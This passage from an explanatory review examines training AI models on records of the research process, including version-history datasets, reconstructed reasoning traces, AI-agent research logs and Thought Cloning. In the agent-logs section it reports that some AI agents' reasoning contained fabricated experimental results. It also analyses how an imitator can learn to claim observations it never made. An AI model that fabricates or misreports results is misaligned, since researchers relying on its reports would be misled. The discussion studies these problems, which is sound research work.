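| Replaced the training algorithm with AdamW | Replace the way the text is split into tokens | 0 | 2 | 2 |

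Points are easy to collect. In the last row, a prediction about an unrelated part of the project earns half marks because both decisions replace something.

The main experiment used trajectories from 19 projects as teaching material and 134 other projects as the test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, made the predictions with different kinds of help. In some conditions it saw whole trajectories from other projects. In others it received written guidance, called a skill, that the stronger model Claude Opus 5 had distilled from the 19 trajectories or from the finished papers alone. Gong and colleagues report these average scores, by the number of decisions the model had already seen:

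| Help given to the model | One decision | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| All 19 trajectories | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| Two trajectories chosen at random | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| The two most relevant trajectories | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| Guidance from the finished papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Guidance from trajectories in shuffled order | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| Guidance from trajectories | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 |

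Guidance from trajectories seems to become less useful as a project goes on. Its benefit over giving the model no help fell from 0.44 points after one decision to 0.27 after two and 0.16 after three. Its advantage over guidance from papers still grew, from 0.20 to 0.33 and then 0.34, because guidance from papers helped after one decision but did worse than no help after two and three.

In the shuffled control, Opus 5 wrote the guidance from the same decisions, but in random order within each project. With this guidance, the model did only slightly better than with no help after one or two decisions, and slightly worse after three. So most of the useful information was in the order. A finished paper includes many of the same decisions but presents them in an order chosen for the reader, which Medawar complained about.

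Opus 5's guidance is an ordered list of rules, much like the ones Newell wrote by hand for the letter puzzle. If a project has data but no way of scoring results, the model should predict that the researchers will define one, and if it has a method and a measure but no ablation, that they will test the newest setting. When no rule fits, the model should predict a small extension of whatever the researchers did last, which the guidance describes as the most common pattern. These rules describe how machine-learning projects usually unfold, so they would help a newcomer anticipate a colleague's next step but not recognize when that step was a mistake.

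A second set of patterns, extracted by the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra, comes closer to research judgement. One is to build a small, tractable problem when several mechanisms could explain the same result. Another is to use a different probe, or a calibrated measurement, to find out whether a disappointing result comes from the thing measured or from the measurement. The bracket researcher did something similar in entry 6, when she doubted her 52% and changed how she removed the head. Gong and colleagues give two examples in which patterns like these led GPT-5.6 Sol to suggest a smaller, more diagnostic experiment instead of an immediate remedy. They chose the examples themselves, so the examples illustrate what might be possible but don't measure a gain.

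### Training a small model

The next experiment changed a model's weights instead of its instructions. Gong and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on 375 examples. These came from 125 trajectories, each used three times, with its first one, two or three decisions as the situation. The penalty was the usual one for imitation learning, −log π(aₜ | p, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model gives to the text of the decision the researchers made. The model's score rose from 1.03 before fine-tuning to a peak of 1.20 after three passes through the data. After that, the model kept getting better at predicting the text of held-out decisions, but its own proposals stopped improving.

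They then used reinforcement learning. For each situation, the model proposed eight decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored them, and training made the above-average proposals more likely and the others less likely. This raised the score to 1.51. Since the reward was similarity to what the researchers did, the training is still a form of imitation.

GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both the reward and the test score, so some of the improvement could come from learning what it scores highly. Gong and colleagues also had Opus 5 score the models. It gave 1.22 before training, 1.33 after fine-tuning and 1.64 after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain remained with a different judge. Opus 5 also ranked guidance from trajectories first after one, two and three decisions.

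### What the scores can support

This evidence suggests that version histories contain information about the order of research decisions that papers lack, and that a model can use it. But even the best scores are low. To test the judge, Gong and colleagues had Opus 5 write decoys for 100 real decisions. Close paraphrases scored a perfect 4, and unrelated decisions scored 0.10. "Adjacent" decisions, which had to be plausible but concern a different part of the project and call for a different action, scored 2.39. The best method's predictions averaged 1.70, so the judge rated them as further from what the researchers did than these deliberately wrong decisions.

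Similarity is also a poor measure of quality. The score doesn't depend on whether the researchers kept the decision, so a model that predicts one of the rules Tran's team dropped a day later does as well as one that predicts the rule they kept. A model may also lose points for proposing a better idea than theirs. Gong and colleagues used similarity because there is no agreed way to grade a decision that no one carried out.

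The label for what became of each decision is also biased. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to mark a decision as retained unless something in the repository indicated otherwise. Researchers often stop using a piece of code without deleting it, so the true share of abandoned decisions is probably higher than 11.5%. The software also read only the main line of each history, so the dataset omits ideas that someone tried on a side branch and never merged. A careful programmer would put the ideas most likely to fail on side branches.

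The most serious gap is that the trajectories contain actions without the results that prompted them. Gong and colleagues removed notebook outputs and the contents of log files to keep the material manageable, leaving only the code. In the bracket project, the trajectory would include the researcher setting each head's output to zero and switching to the average in a later commit, but not the 52% that made her switch. Without that number, a model trained to predict her next move can only learn what people usually do next.

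Reasons are even rarer. A commit message can contain one, but many are only a few words long. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed not to invent intentions, causes or failed experiments, and to label what a decision changed instead of why it was made. This was sensible, since plausible guesses at the researchers' motives would have contaminated the record. It also means the dataset has no counterpart to entry 5 of the bracket log, where the researcher wrote why she distrusted her result.

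Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the decisions and also judged the predictions, so any error in how it identifies research decisions could affect both the reference answers and the marking. Agreement with Opus 5 reduces this concern about the marking but not about the reference answers. The results would be more convincing if the researchers who made the commits checked a few dozen trajectories, and they could also identify decisions the software missed.

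### Formats that keep the failures

Several groups would rather record the research process as work goes on than recover it from repositories later. Samsonau thinks science should work like software development, where developers record every change and anyone can copy an earlier version of a project and take it in another direction. Suppose one team of climate modellers disagrees with another about how to represent clouds. At present it publishes a rival paper. Under Samsonau's proposal, it would copy the other team's work up to the disputed assumption, change the assumption and continue from there, so that readers could see exactly where the two projects diverged.

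He supports this with the example of open software and gives no measurements from science. The ResearchTrails filters suggest that having the software he recommends is not enough. The researchers in that dataset already had it, but most of those who linked to a repository left a history too short to be useful.

Keeping records by hand is hard even for enthusiasts. *Reflections on Traceability for Visualization Research* (Rogers, Akbaba and colleagues, 2026) describes tRRRacer, a tool for recording research material and linking it into a story of how a result came about. The team built it after several years of collecting emails, sketches, photographs and interview transcripts from their own design projects, but the experiment didn't produce a tool they could release. They concluded that screenshots mean little to anyone except the person who took them, so researchers have to add notes on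 what was happening and why each item matters, which is also the information missing from the commits.

Liu and colleagues hope to shift that work to software. Their agent-native research artifact is a folder of plain files that would replace the paper as the main product of a project. It has four parts: the claims and the logic behind them, the code, the raw results, and a graph of everything the researchers tried. Each dead end has an entry in the graph, with the hypothesis, how it failed and what the researchers learnt. A program called the Live Research Manager fills in the folder after each working session, using the researcher's conversation with an AI coding assistant. It tags each event by whether it came from the researcher or the AI, and an AI's suggestion doesn't count as a decision until the researcher confirms it.

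The new format improved AI agents' results in two tests, but neither test can separate the benefit of the format from that of the extra information it contained. In the first, Liu and colleagues asked an agent 450 questions about 30 projects. It answered 93.7% correctly from the new format and 72.4% from the ordinary paper and code. The largest difference was on 35 questions about failed attempts, where it scored 81.4% against 15.7%. However, the artifacts had been compiled from more material than the paper and code. For some projects this included records of failed runs, and for others a list of reproduction requirements written by experts. The agent did better largely because it had this extra information. The same applies to the second test, in which agents tried to reproduce results from 15 papers and the success rate rose from 57.4% to 64.4%.

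A third test is more relevant to the value of recorded failures. Agents had eight hours and up to $50 of computing to improve on a reference solution to each of five machine-learning engineering tasks. Some received a conventional write-up of the solution and its code. Others also received a record of earlier AI agents' attempts, from which Liu and colleagues had removed every attempt that beat the reference. The agents with the record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one task, the agent without the record tried a method after 19 minutes, gave up, and tried the same method again more than five hours later.

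The agents with the record finished ahead on only three of the five tasks. On one of the other two, the agent without the record thought of compressing the input into smaller numbers, an idea that appears nowhere in the record, while the agent with the record stuck to a design it recommended. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Liu and colleagues repeated those two tasks with the older Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the record won both. They infer that a record of past attempts helps most when it contains ideas the model wouldn't have had, and that it can hold back a more capable model. If they are right, a corpus of failures could become less useful as models improve, at least for models to consult. They didn't train a model on these records, but they expect every rejection and revision in them to be a useful training signal.

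*XScientist* (Luo, 2026) goes furthest in preserving failures, though for research done by AI agents rather than people. In the system it describes, nobody can overwrite an earlier entry through the ordinary interface. A correction becomes a new entry linked to the old one, and failed, cancelled and rejected attempts stay in the history. Luo tests whether the system detects tampering with its records, but does not claim that it improves scientific discovery. Luo also points out that no such system can recover an event that nobody recorded.

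This limit applies to all existing literature. Liu and colleagues provide a second program, the ARA Compiler, which converts published papers and their code into the new format, including the graph of what the researchers tried. Given just the paper, it can include only the dead ends the paper mentions.

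## Reasoning reconstructed from finished papers

It is much easier to have a language model invent the missing reasoning. The model takes a finished paper and writes a reconstructed trace, a plausible account of the thinking that could have led to the paper. Nobody has to record anything, and any published paper can be used. Gong and colleagues found usable version histories for only 599 projects, whereas one of the reconstruction projects below processed 1.8 million papers.

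*COGTRL* (2026), a project to train models as research assistants, illustrates the basic method. GPT-4o extracts a paper's goals, constraints and method steps, then writes three versions of the thought behind each step. Three language models score every version from 1 to 5 on six criteria. These models can judge whether a thought is plausible, but they cannot check whether the researcher had it.

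### Writing towards a known answer

The model that writes the trace usually has the paper's outcome in advance. Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026) used this deliberately in *Agentic-Ideation*. To train a model to come up with research ideas by exploring the literature, they gave an AI agent the references from each of a set of accepted machine-learning papers and let it search, look for gaps and propose an idea. At first they kept a trace only if the agent arrived at the paper's idea, which took 12 attempts on average. They then showed the agent the idea in advance, and one attempt was enough.

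The agent already knows the paper's idea, and it writes two thoughts at every step. In the private thought, it compares its current position with that idea and picks the tool that will bring it closer. In the public thought, it justifies the same choice using only what it has found so far. The training data includes only the public thoughts. The method is designed to produce reasons that didn't cause the agent's choices, like the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for theirs.

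The traces were still useful for training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,646 of them and tested it on 300 recent papers. Four language models rated the fine-tuned model's ideas 6.67 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.90 for the same model before training. Human experts who didn't know which model had produced which idea gave 6.45 and 5.55. But only the fine-tuned model could search the literature. Without the search tool, its score fell to 5.99, so much of the gain may have come from looking things up.

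### IdeaTrail

Guo (2026), in *IdeaTrail*, tries to keep the answer away from the model that writes the trace. Guo calls the difficulty "the hindsight problem". Many paths could lead to the same proposal, and a model that has read the proposal tends to write early steps that depend on a method, benchmark or term the researcher hadn't reached yet. IdeaTrail therefore divides the work between an Advisor, which has the finished proposal, and a Generator, which doesn't. The process has seven steps:

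1. People choose finished papers and proposals. Software extracts the research question, thesis, method, evaluation and risks from each proposal, without adding anything.
2. It prepares notes for the Advisor, including "leakage locks", which specify the points that may not appear before a given stage.
3. It writes the opening request for the Generator. This gives a broad direction but leaves out the proposal's title and the names of its methods and benchmarks.
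4. It writes target versions of four documents: an audit of claims in the literature, a synthesis, a list of candidate ideas and a proposal. The Generator never sees them. A planner then sets milestones, so that in a 50-turn trace the early turns go to gathering evidence and the late ones to choosing an idea and writing it up.
5. The Generator produces one turn at a time. It reasons, searches, reads papers and edits its own versions of the documents. Its tools respect a cut-off date, to keep out papers that didn't exist when the original idea emerged.
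6. The Advisor and a separate verifier check the turns. They send the Generator back if it reveals part of the answer too early, searches for a paper's full title before coming across it, invents evidence or a web link, or drifts away from the problem.
7. Once the Generator has picked an idea, a judge compares it with the real one. If the problem, mechanism and direction match, the Generator goes on to write a proposal. Otherwise the trace ends with the idea.

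In some cases the Generator also receives a portrait of the researcher, a summary of the first author's knowledge and habits based on their earlier papers.

The result is 1,170 traces, of which 688 end in a proposal and 482 in an idea. Their median length is 134 messages and about 111,000 tokens. Nearly 88% of the tool calls are for searching or reading, so the traces contain much more of the reading behind an idea than a paper does.

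Hiding the proposal from the Generator removes the most obvious leaks, but the Advisor still steers every trace towards a known endpoint by rejecting turns that stray. Guo acknowledges that the traces may therefore be tidier than real research and contain too few failures. The cut-off date also applies only to the tools. Most of these dates are in 2025, so if the Generator's underlying model was trained later, it may have learnt the finished paper during pretraining.

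Guo reports detailed statistics and an automated quality check that gave 754 traces the top grade, but warns that the grades aren't a general measure of quality. Guo did not run a large-scale human evaluation. IdeaTrail provides a recipe and a dataset, but Guo did not establish that training on the traces improves a research agent.

### How a lucky find becomes a plan

The bracket paper shows what hindsight does to a trace. Given only its one published sentence about the attention head, a model might reconstruct the reasoning like this (the trace is invented):

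> The network could have memorised its training strings, so I should measure accuracy on unseen ones. One network's result might be a fluke, so I'll train three. Setting a head's output to zero could disrupt the later layers, so I'll replace it with its average.

Every step in the reconstruction is sensible and consistent with the paper, but the researcher planned none of it. According to her log, she switched to the average because 52% looked suspicious, built the new test set after noticing something odd about the short strings, and trained the other two networks last. The two days she spent on neurons are missing from the reconstruction.

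A model trained on the invented version would learn to take these precautions from the start, which is useful, but it wouldn't learn to spot an odd number after forgetting one of them. IdeaTrail's checks would not catch this problem, since the trace has no leaks and its steps come in a natural order. Guo's rules require some uncertainty and rejected ideas, but the Generator has to invent those failures too, and it may invent ones that no competent researcher would have had.

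The same gap appears in a real project described in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), on generating text from a table when only a few hundred examples are available. The published method combines a pretrained language model with a switch that lets it copy values from the table. A reconstruction of the reasoning could easily be that pretrained models write fluently and tables need copying, so the two should be combined.

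But the researchers, who confirmed the history to Li and Chen, had begun with a pointer-generator, an older kind of network that already switched between writing its own words and copying. It copied reasonably well but wrote ungrammatical sentences. They concluded that copying was easy to learn from a few examples but fluent writing wasn't. They then searched and found pretrained models, which had only just been released, so the same search a year earlier would have found much less. When they reread the pointer-generator paper, they saw that they could replace the half that wrote words with a pretrained model.

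Li and Chen consider reconstruction unreliable partly because, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, people have limited access to their past reasoning. The same problem affects Li and Chen's own case studies, because the researchers gave their accounts afterwards. Li and Chen recommend recording the steps and reasons during a project.

### What a reconstruction cannot contain

These problems have a common source, and better prompts or stricter checks can't remove it. Let T be what the researcher actually thought and did, P the finished paper, M the model that writes the reconstruction (with everything it learnt in training), and R the reconstructed trace. Mutual information, written I(T; R), measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T on average. The model produces R from P, M and some random choices that have nothing to do with the researcher. Someone who already has P and M therefore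 learns nothing more about T from R:

I(T; R | P, M) = 0, and so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; P, M).

By the data processing inequality, reasoning reconstructed only from a paper cannot contain more information about the original reasoning than the paper does. A panel of critics doesn't help if the critics also work only from the paper. New evidence does help, and the portraits in IdeaTrail are a small example because they draw on the first author's earlier papers, which contain some information about how that person works.

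Suppose that half of the researchers who might have published the bracket sentence planned the unseen strings from the start, and the other half discovered the need for them by accident. Someone who reads only the paper should then put the probability of a plan at 0.5. If a model writes the planned version nine times out of ten, whatever happened, its traces give no reason to change that estimate. But a student model trained on the traces learns to expect a plan with probability 0.9. Its average log loss when predicting what the researchers did is −½ ln 0.9 − ½ ln 0.1, or about 1.20, which is worse than the 0.69 of a student that assumed even odds.

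A better-informed model could get the proportions right, but it would have to learn them from records of the research process, such as memoirs, blog posts or published logs. Its reconstructions would then repeat information that people had already recorded.

A reconstructed reasoning trace can show the habits of the model that wrote it more clearly than the researcher's. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, had three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model write deliberation around the same papers. In a sample of 10,000 papers, the middle-sized model used the word "wait" 7.3 times per 10,000 words and the largest 2.0 times. Because the papers were identical, the difference comes entirely from the models. Xu and colleagues accept that their method produces a plausible writing process and that the original authors'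 actual deliberation "remains unknown".

### Why invented steps can still improve a model

The inequality limits what a trace can reveal about one researcher, but a trace can still help a model compute an answer. For example, a test problem might ask for the larger of two consecutive square numbers that differ by 35. The question fully determines the answer, but a small network that has to answer immediately must do all the algebra in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes that (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1 = 35, then that n = 17, and then that 18² = 324, each step is easy to predict from the one before. The written steps add no information about the answer, but they divide the computation into steps small enough for the network to compute.

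Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, applied this idea to ordinary web text. They treat a text X as the compressed result of a longer train of thought Z, which the reader can't see, and write the joint probability of the two as p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z). They cut each document into pieces of about eight sentences and asked GPT-4o-mini for the background knowledge and reasoning behind each piece. One web page included an instruction to shift data to an average of zero before a statistical analysis, and GPT-4o-mini added the explanation that skipping this step would distort the results.

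They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. They sometimes put the thought before the text, so that the model learnt to reason its way to the text, and sometimes after it, so that the model learnt to infer thoughts from text. They compared this with other methods that used the same amount of training, and tested each model on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training material | MATH score |
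|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of mathematical web text, repeated | 5.74% |
| 8 billion tokens of such text, without repetition | 11.18% |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens | 11.06% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning mixed in | 19.36% |
| The 480 million tokens with inferred thoughts kept separate | 25.38% |

Training on the inferred thoughts helped TinyLlama more than training on about 17 times as much human text. But GPT-4o-mini is much more capable than TinyLlama, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge passing to the smaller model. Ruan and colleagues point out that the stronger model's ability would then limit the smaller model's.

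Their second experiment partly separates the two explanations. After a first stage with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, the small model wrote its own. It proposed four thoughts Z for each piece of text X and weighted each by w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X), where p is the joint probability of the thought and the text, and q is the probability the model gave the thought when it had already seen the text. One of the four was picked at random, with higher-weighted thoughts more likely to be chosen. This favours thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the text easy to predict. A fresh copy of the original model then trained on the chosen thoughts and wrote new ones, and the cycle repeated. MATH scores rose for three rounds without further help from a stronger model, so at least part of the benefit comes from spending more computation on the same text.

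This way of choosing thoughts suits mathematics, where a direct route to the result is usually the best thing to learn. Applied to research papers, it would probably increase the hindsight in the reconstructed reasoning. It would tend to choose a thought such as "I should test on unseen strings" over "odd, the short strings don't suffer", because the first makes the bracket sentence easier to predict.

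Xu and colleagues reconstructed the thinking behind the writing of research papers, not the research itself. They kept the text of 1.8 million papers unchanged and had a model add a writing request, an overall plan and some deliberation before each section. They then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on a sample of the expanded papers and, for comparison, another on the same papers as plain text. Finally, they gave both copies, and a third that had no extra papers, the same fine-tuning for writing.

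The model's average score across four writing tests was 51.9 without the papers, 52.1 after training on the plain papers, and between 53.5 and 54.3 after training on the expanded versions. Two other judges also ranked the expanded versions ahead of the plain papers. After a different round of fine-tuning, general reasoning scores stayed between 45.7 and 46.8, compared with 46.3 for a model that had no extra papers. Training on invented deliberation about how to write a paper seems to have improved the model's writing somewhat, but there is no sign that it improved its reasoning.

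### Logs of AI agents at work

Another way to get many traces without recording people is to let AI agents do research and keep the logs. The logs are written during the work rather than reconstructed from the result. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, built what appears to be the largest such collection. Their system, Scientist World, turns machine-learning papers into tasks that an agent can attempt on a computer. Other agents first reproduce the paper's method, often at a smaller scale. The agent then tries to improve on it, starting either from that method or from only a statement of the problem. The first release has 1,000 tasks.

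Lu and colleagues save each attempt as a Git repository, with a commit after every turn. Each repository contains the agent's ideas and revisions, its code, and the logs and scores of its experiments. The corpus includes attempts that did worse than the original paper. It covers about 6,400 hours of work and the average attempt lasted 5.4 hours, so there are roughly 1,200 attempts. Each attempt included 25 experiments on average.

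All the information in a reconstructed trace comes from the paper and the model. An agent's log also contains results from running code, which the agent didn't know beforehand. If the agent changes course after a bad score, it had actually seen that score. The log therefore contains evidence about which methods work and how the agent responds to failure. Its only information about human researchers is what the agent learned from human writing and shows in its behaviour.

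Even a real log can contain false statements. Some of the agents' reasoning included fabricated results, which Lu and colleagues removed before training a model on the reasoning. They also reworded claims about experiments as conceptual ones. Each repository includes logs of the experiments that were run, so someone can check an agent's claims against them. A reconstructed trace has no experiments behind it, so its claims can't be checked this way.

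One study trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. It first fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, each pairing a task with an attempt's reasoning and final idea, then used reinforcement learning on 1,500 ideas that agents had already tried, with the measured results as the reward. Before training and after each stage, the model proposed one idea for each of ten papers it hadn't trained on, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried the ideas out. On a scale where 0 matches the original paper and 100 is the typical size of the change that leading models achieved, the median idea scored 41 before training, 84 after fine-tuning and 106 after reinforcement learning. With only one idea per paper at each stage, the exact numbers could easily change. The fine-tuning examples ended with the final idea and left out the experiments in between, so the model learned from failed attempts mainly through low rewards and had little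 chance to imitate how an agent recovered from them.

These logs differ from a human researcher's in what they cover as well as in who produced them. Lu and colleagues' software took each task's problem, measure of success and constraints from a published paper, so the agent never has to decide whether brackets are worth studying. The agent has at most 200 turns and 30 hours of graphics-processor time, and never has to consider abandoning a project that has taken a month.

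## Training a model on records of reasoning

A researcher's log and an AI agent's log have the same form, so a team could train a model on either in the same way. It would cut the record into steps, each with a context c (everything the researcher has seen and done so far), a thought z and an action a. The model learns to predict the thought from the context, and then the action from the context and the thought together. Over a whole record the penalty is

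L = −Σₜ [log p(zₜ | cₜ) + log p(aₜ | cₜ, zₜ)].

MIRI planned the same split for its dungeon stories. Once trained, the model writes a thought, acts on it, and adds the result to the context for the next step.

In the bracket log, for example, the researcher removed an attention head, accuracy fell to 52%, and she then replaced the head's output with its average. Suppose a half-trained model gives a probability of 0.3 to the thought that her method of removal is at fault. It gives her next action a probability of 0.6 after that thought and 0.05 after any other. The overall probability of her action is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215.

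Because the log includes entry 5, in which she suspected the method, training directly raises the probability of that suspicion from 0.3. If it rises to 0.8, the probability of her action rises from 0.215 to 0.49. The model also learns something about doubting convenient numbers, which is useful well beyond brackets. If the log contained only the action, training would raise the action's probability in whatever way was easiest, perhaps by making averages more likely everywhere.

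### Thought Cloning

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) tested this objective against behavioural cloning, which copies only actions. Their agent moved around BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. It received a mission in English, such as going to one object and then opening a door, and could see only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it. Some missions took hundreds of steps.

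Hu and Clune generated the thoughts automatically. BabyAI comes with a hand-coded program that can solve any layout, and they translated the program's internal plan into sentences such as "open red door to explore". This gave them a million trajectories. To imitate messy real commentary, they gave each step a 1% chance of being followed by a random thought and a few random actions.

One network generated the thoughts, and another chose actions from the mission, the observations and the current thought. Hu and Clune weighted the thought penalty twice as heavily as the action penalty. The agent learnt faster than one trained by behavioural cloning and succeeded more often by the end of training. It also beat an agent of nearly the same design and size that wasn't trained on thoughts, so the gain didn't come from the extra parameters. The advantage over behavioural cloning grew as the test missions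 became longer or more complicated than the training ones.

When Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, it succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest missions. Its actions therefore depended on its thoughts, and most of its failures came from them. This dependence also made the agent easier to control. Hu and Clune forbade certain actions, such as touching anything red, and halted the agent whenever it planned one in its thoughts. This prevented nearly all violations without further training.

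These conditions are nearly ideal for learning from thoughts, because the solver's plan caused its actions and the translation gave that plan in full at every step. People's explanations are much less reliable. The shoppers, for example, never mentioned the position of the stockings. The experiment shows that accurate thoughts help an imitator, but not whether people's thoughts are accurate enough.

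Hu and Clune expected the method to work best on huge collections of people talking while they work, such as YouTube videos with transcripts. Nobody appears to have tested it on that scale. Hu and Clune also suggested giving language models a separate channel for thoughts, and today's reasoning models have something similar. But those models learned to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning or from other models' outputs. The nearest test in research is the fine-tuning on ResearchTrails, which contains the researchers' decisions in order but not their thoughts.

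### Context that nobody recorded

The objective assumes that c contains what the researcher was responding to. Suppose she looks at a training curve after each experiment. She drops the experiment 80% of the time when the curve looks odd and 5% of the time otherwise. A third of the curves look odd, and her log records the decisions but not the curves. An imitator can then learn only her overall rate:

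⅓ × 0.80 + ⅔ × 0.05 = 0.30.

It drops 30% of experiments whatever the curve looks like. Over 300 experiments, the average result is:

| | Drops out of 100 with odd curves | Drops out of 200 with normal curves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Imitator | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The imitator gives up on experiments exactly as often as the researcher does, but two thirds of the ones it drops are ones she would almost always have continued. Its average penalty per decision is 0.61, compared with 0.30 for a model given the curves. More logs of the same kind won't reduce the imitator's penalty, because none of them include the curves.

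Recording a researcher's thoughts without the curves she was looking at can make matters worse. If she writes "that curve looks odd" and drops the experiment about a third of the time, a model that can't see the curves learns to write the sentence about a third of the time, at random. It then drops the experiment for a reason that sounds plausible but has nothing to do with the data, so training has in effect taught it to report things it hasn't observed.

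In ResearchTrails, Gong and colleagues kept the code but removed most of the results. Saving the numbers and charts along with the log would fill this gap, and doing so is easy when they appear on a screen. It is harder to record something said in conversation, such as a remark over lunch that leads the researcher to change direction.

### Small errors in long projects

Even a complete log covers only the situations the researcher encountered, and a single odd choice by an imitator can lead to a situation that no log contains. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if an imitator errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert would reach, its extra loss over T steps can grow in proportion to εT².

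The expected number of wrong steps can grow with the square of the number of steps because the imitator may be unable to recover from a mistake. In the worst case, it errs at every step after its first mistake, so an early mistake leads to more wrong steps than a late one. If the chance of a first mistake at each step is ε, the expected number of wrong steps over T steps is Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], summed from t = 1 to T, which is roughly εT²/2 when εT is small.

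The median project in ResearchTrails had 15 decisions and the longest had 205. With a 1% error rate per decision, an imitator that never recovers from a mistake would make, on average, about 1.1 wrong decisions in the median project and about 119 in the longest. An imitator that recovers by the next step would average about 0.15 in the median project and 2 in the longest.

Research is rarely as unforgiving as the worst case, because people can see from a bad result that something is wrong. But a model has to learn how to respond to bad results, and one of the better arguments for collecting process records is that they contain many examples of this, while papers contain few. Hu and Clune ran into this problem when they trained an early version of their agent entirely on the solver's perfect thoughts. In tests, it often switched back and forth between the same wrong plans. They solved this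 by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training, because switching all at once had produced too many nonsensical thoughts.

A researcher's log shows how she recovered from her own mistakes, but a model may make different ones. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy in which the learner acts, an expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and her answers are added to the training data. For research, this would mean experienced people reading a model's half-finished projects and writing down what they would do next. This takes far more effort than recording researchers at work, but the answers would address the mistakes the model actually makes.

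### Learning to reason without human examples

The strongest objection to collecting human records is that models have learnt to reason at length without them. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training R1-Zero from a pretrained model by rewarding it for correct answers to problems a program could check and for using the required answer format. R1-Zero began to write long chains of reasoning in which it checked its work and changed its approach. For its main model, R1, DeepSeek also used a small set of long worked examples at the start of training.

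Other developers now use both imitation and reinforcement learning. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey, describes the typical pipeline as fine-tuning on reasoning traces followed by reinforcement learning. The traces usually come from a stronger model.

Reinforcement learning also eases both problems described above. A model that learns by trial and error practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to, and it trains with the same information it will have in use. If it can learn for itself when to doubt a result, collecting records of researchers' doubts is an expensive way to teach it the same thing.

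### Human and model reasoning as training data

Two 2025 studies make the objection stronger by comparing human and model reasoning directly. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on one solution to each of 50 hard competition problems. In one condition, the solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. In others, they came from volunteers who had competed in mathematics. The researchers asked the volunteers to document their thinking in great detail, then revised the solutions three times. They tested each model on 256 other competition problems, with 64 attempts at each.

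| Source of the 50 solutions | Accuracy of a single attempt | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, correct answers | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, incorrect answers | 21.2% | 33.6% |
| Volunteers, detailed account of their thinking | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| The same, with labelled phases such as "But wait..." | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with simple special cases tried first | 3.9% | 10.9% |
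| The same, with steps in the order people might discover them | 4.5% | 13.3% |

Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model without long reasoning, scored 11.7% and 16.1% with no extra training. Fifty solutions are too few to teach much mathematics, and Du and colleagues conclude that QwQ's traces led the base model to use a way of working it was already capable of. The human solutions did not. Editing them with a language model before training improved the results, but at best the trained model matched the larger one.

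The volunteers' solutions, however, were not records of their reasoning as it happened. Du and colleagues point out that people usually write up a solution after working it out informally, and put conclusions before the steps that led to them. For the final version, the team reconstructed an order of discovery by rearranging the steps. QwQ, by contrast, produced its traces while solving the problems. The study therefore shows that a model learns more from traces recorded while another model solves a problem than from solutions that people carefully write up afterward. Recordings of the volunteers at work might have been better training data, but Du and colleagues also suspect that differences in style between volunteers made their solutions harder to learn from, and recordings would differ even more.

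The other study, *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), used smaller models, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. It fine-tuned each model separately on correct human solutions from standard datasets, a stronger model's solutions with correct answers, and the stronger model's solutions with wrong answers. On school-level word problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% when trained with the human solutions, 58% with the model solutions that had correct answers, and 59% with those that had wrong answers. Differences on harder mathematics were much smaller. Each figure is the best test score from its training run, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

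Chandra and colleagues give two reasons why wrong solutions could help. First, many were mostly sound, with a slip near the end, while some solutions with correct answers had faulty reasoning. In one, the model counted the same combinations of school courses twice and still reached the correct total. Second, the model-written text was closer to what the student model would have written. Gemma-2-2B's initial training loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.57 on the model-written ones. Training on human solutions paraphrased by a language model, instead of the originals, raised accuracy on the harder mathematics from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-weight version.

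Familiar wording was not enough. Chandra and colleagues also had the stronger model write solutions full of invented formulas. These started with a low penalty too (0.59), but training on them alone brought Gemma-2-2B down to 8%. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) cites earlier work with a related finding that answers from the strongest teacher aren't always the best training material for a student.

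A model might learn poorly from a researcher's raw notes, because they are further from its usual output than a textbook solution is. Paraphrasing could help by replacing the notes' clipped, private wording. But the notes are also hard to predict because they record decisions the model wouldn't have expected, and those decisions are the reason for collecting them. A paraphraser that turned "Too good" into "I then verified the result" would make the notes easier to predict by removing the researcher's doubt.

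### How people's traces differ from models'

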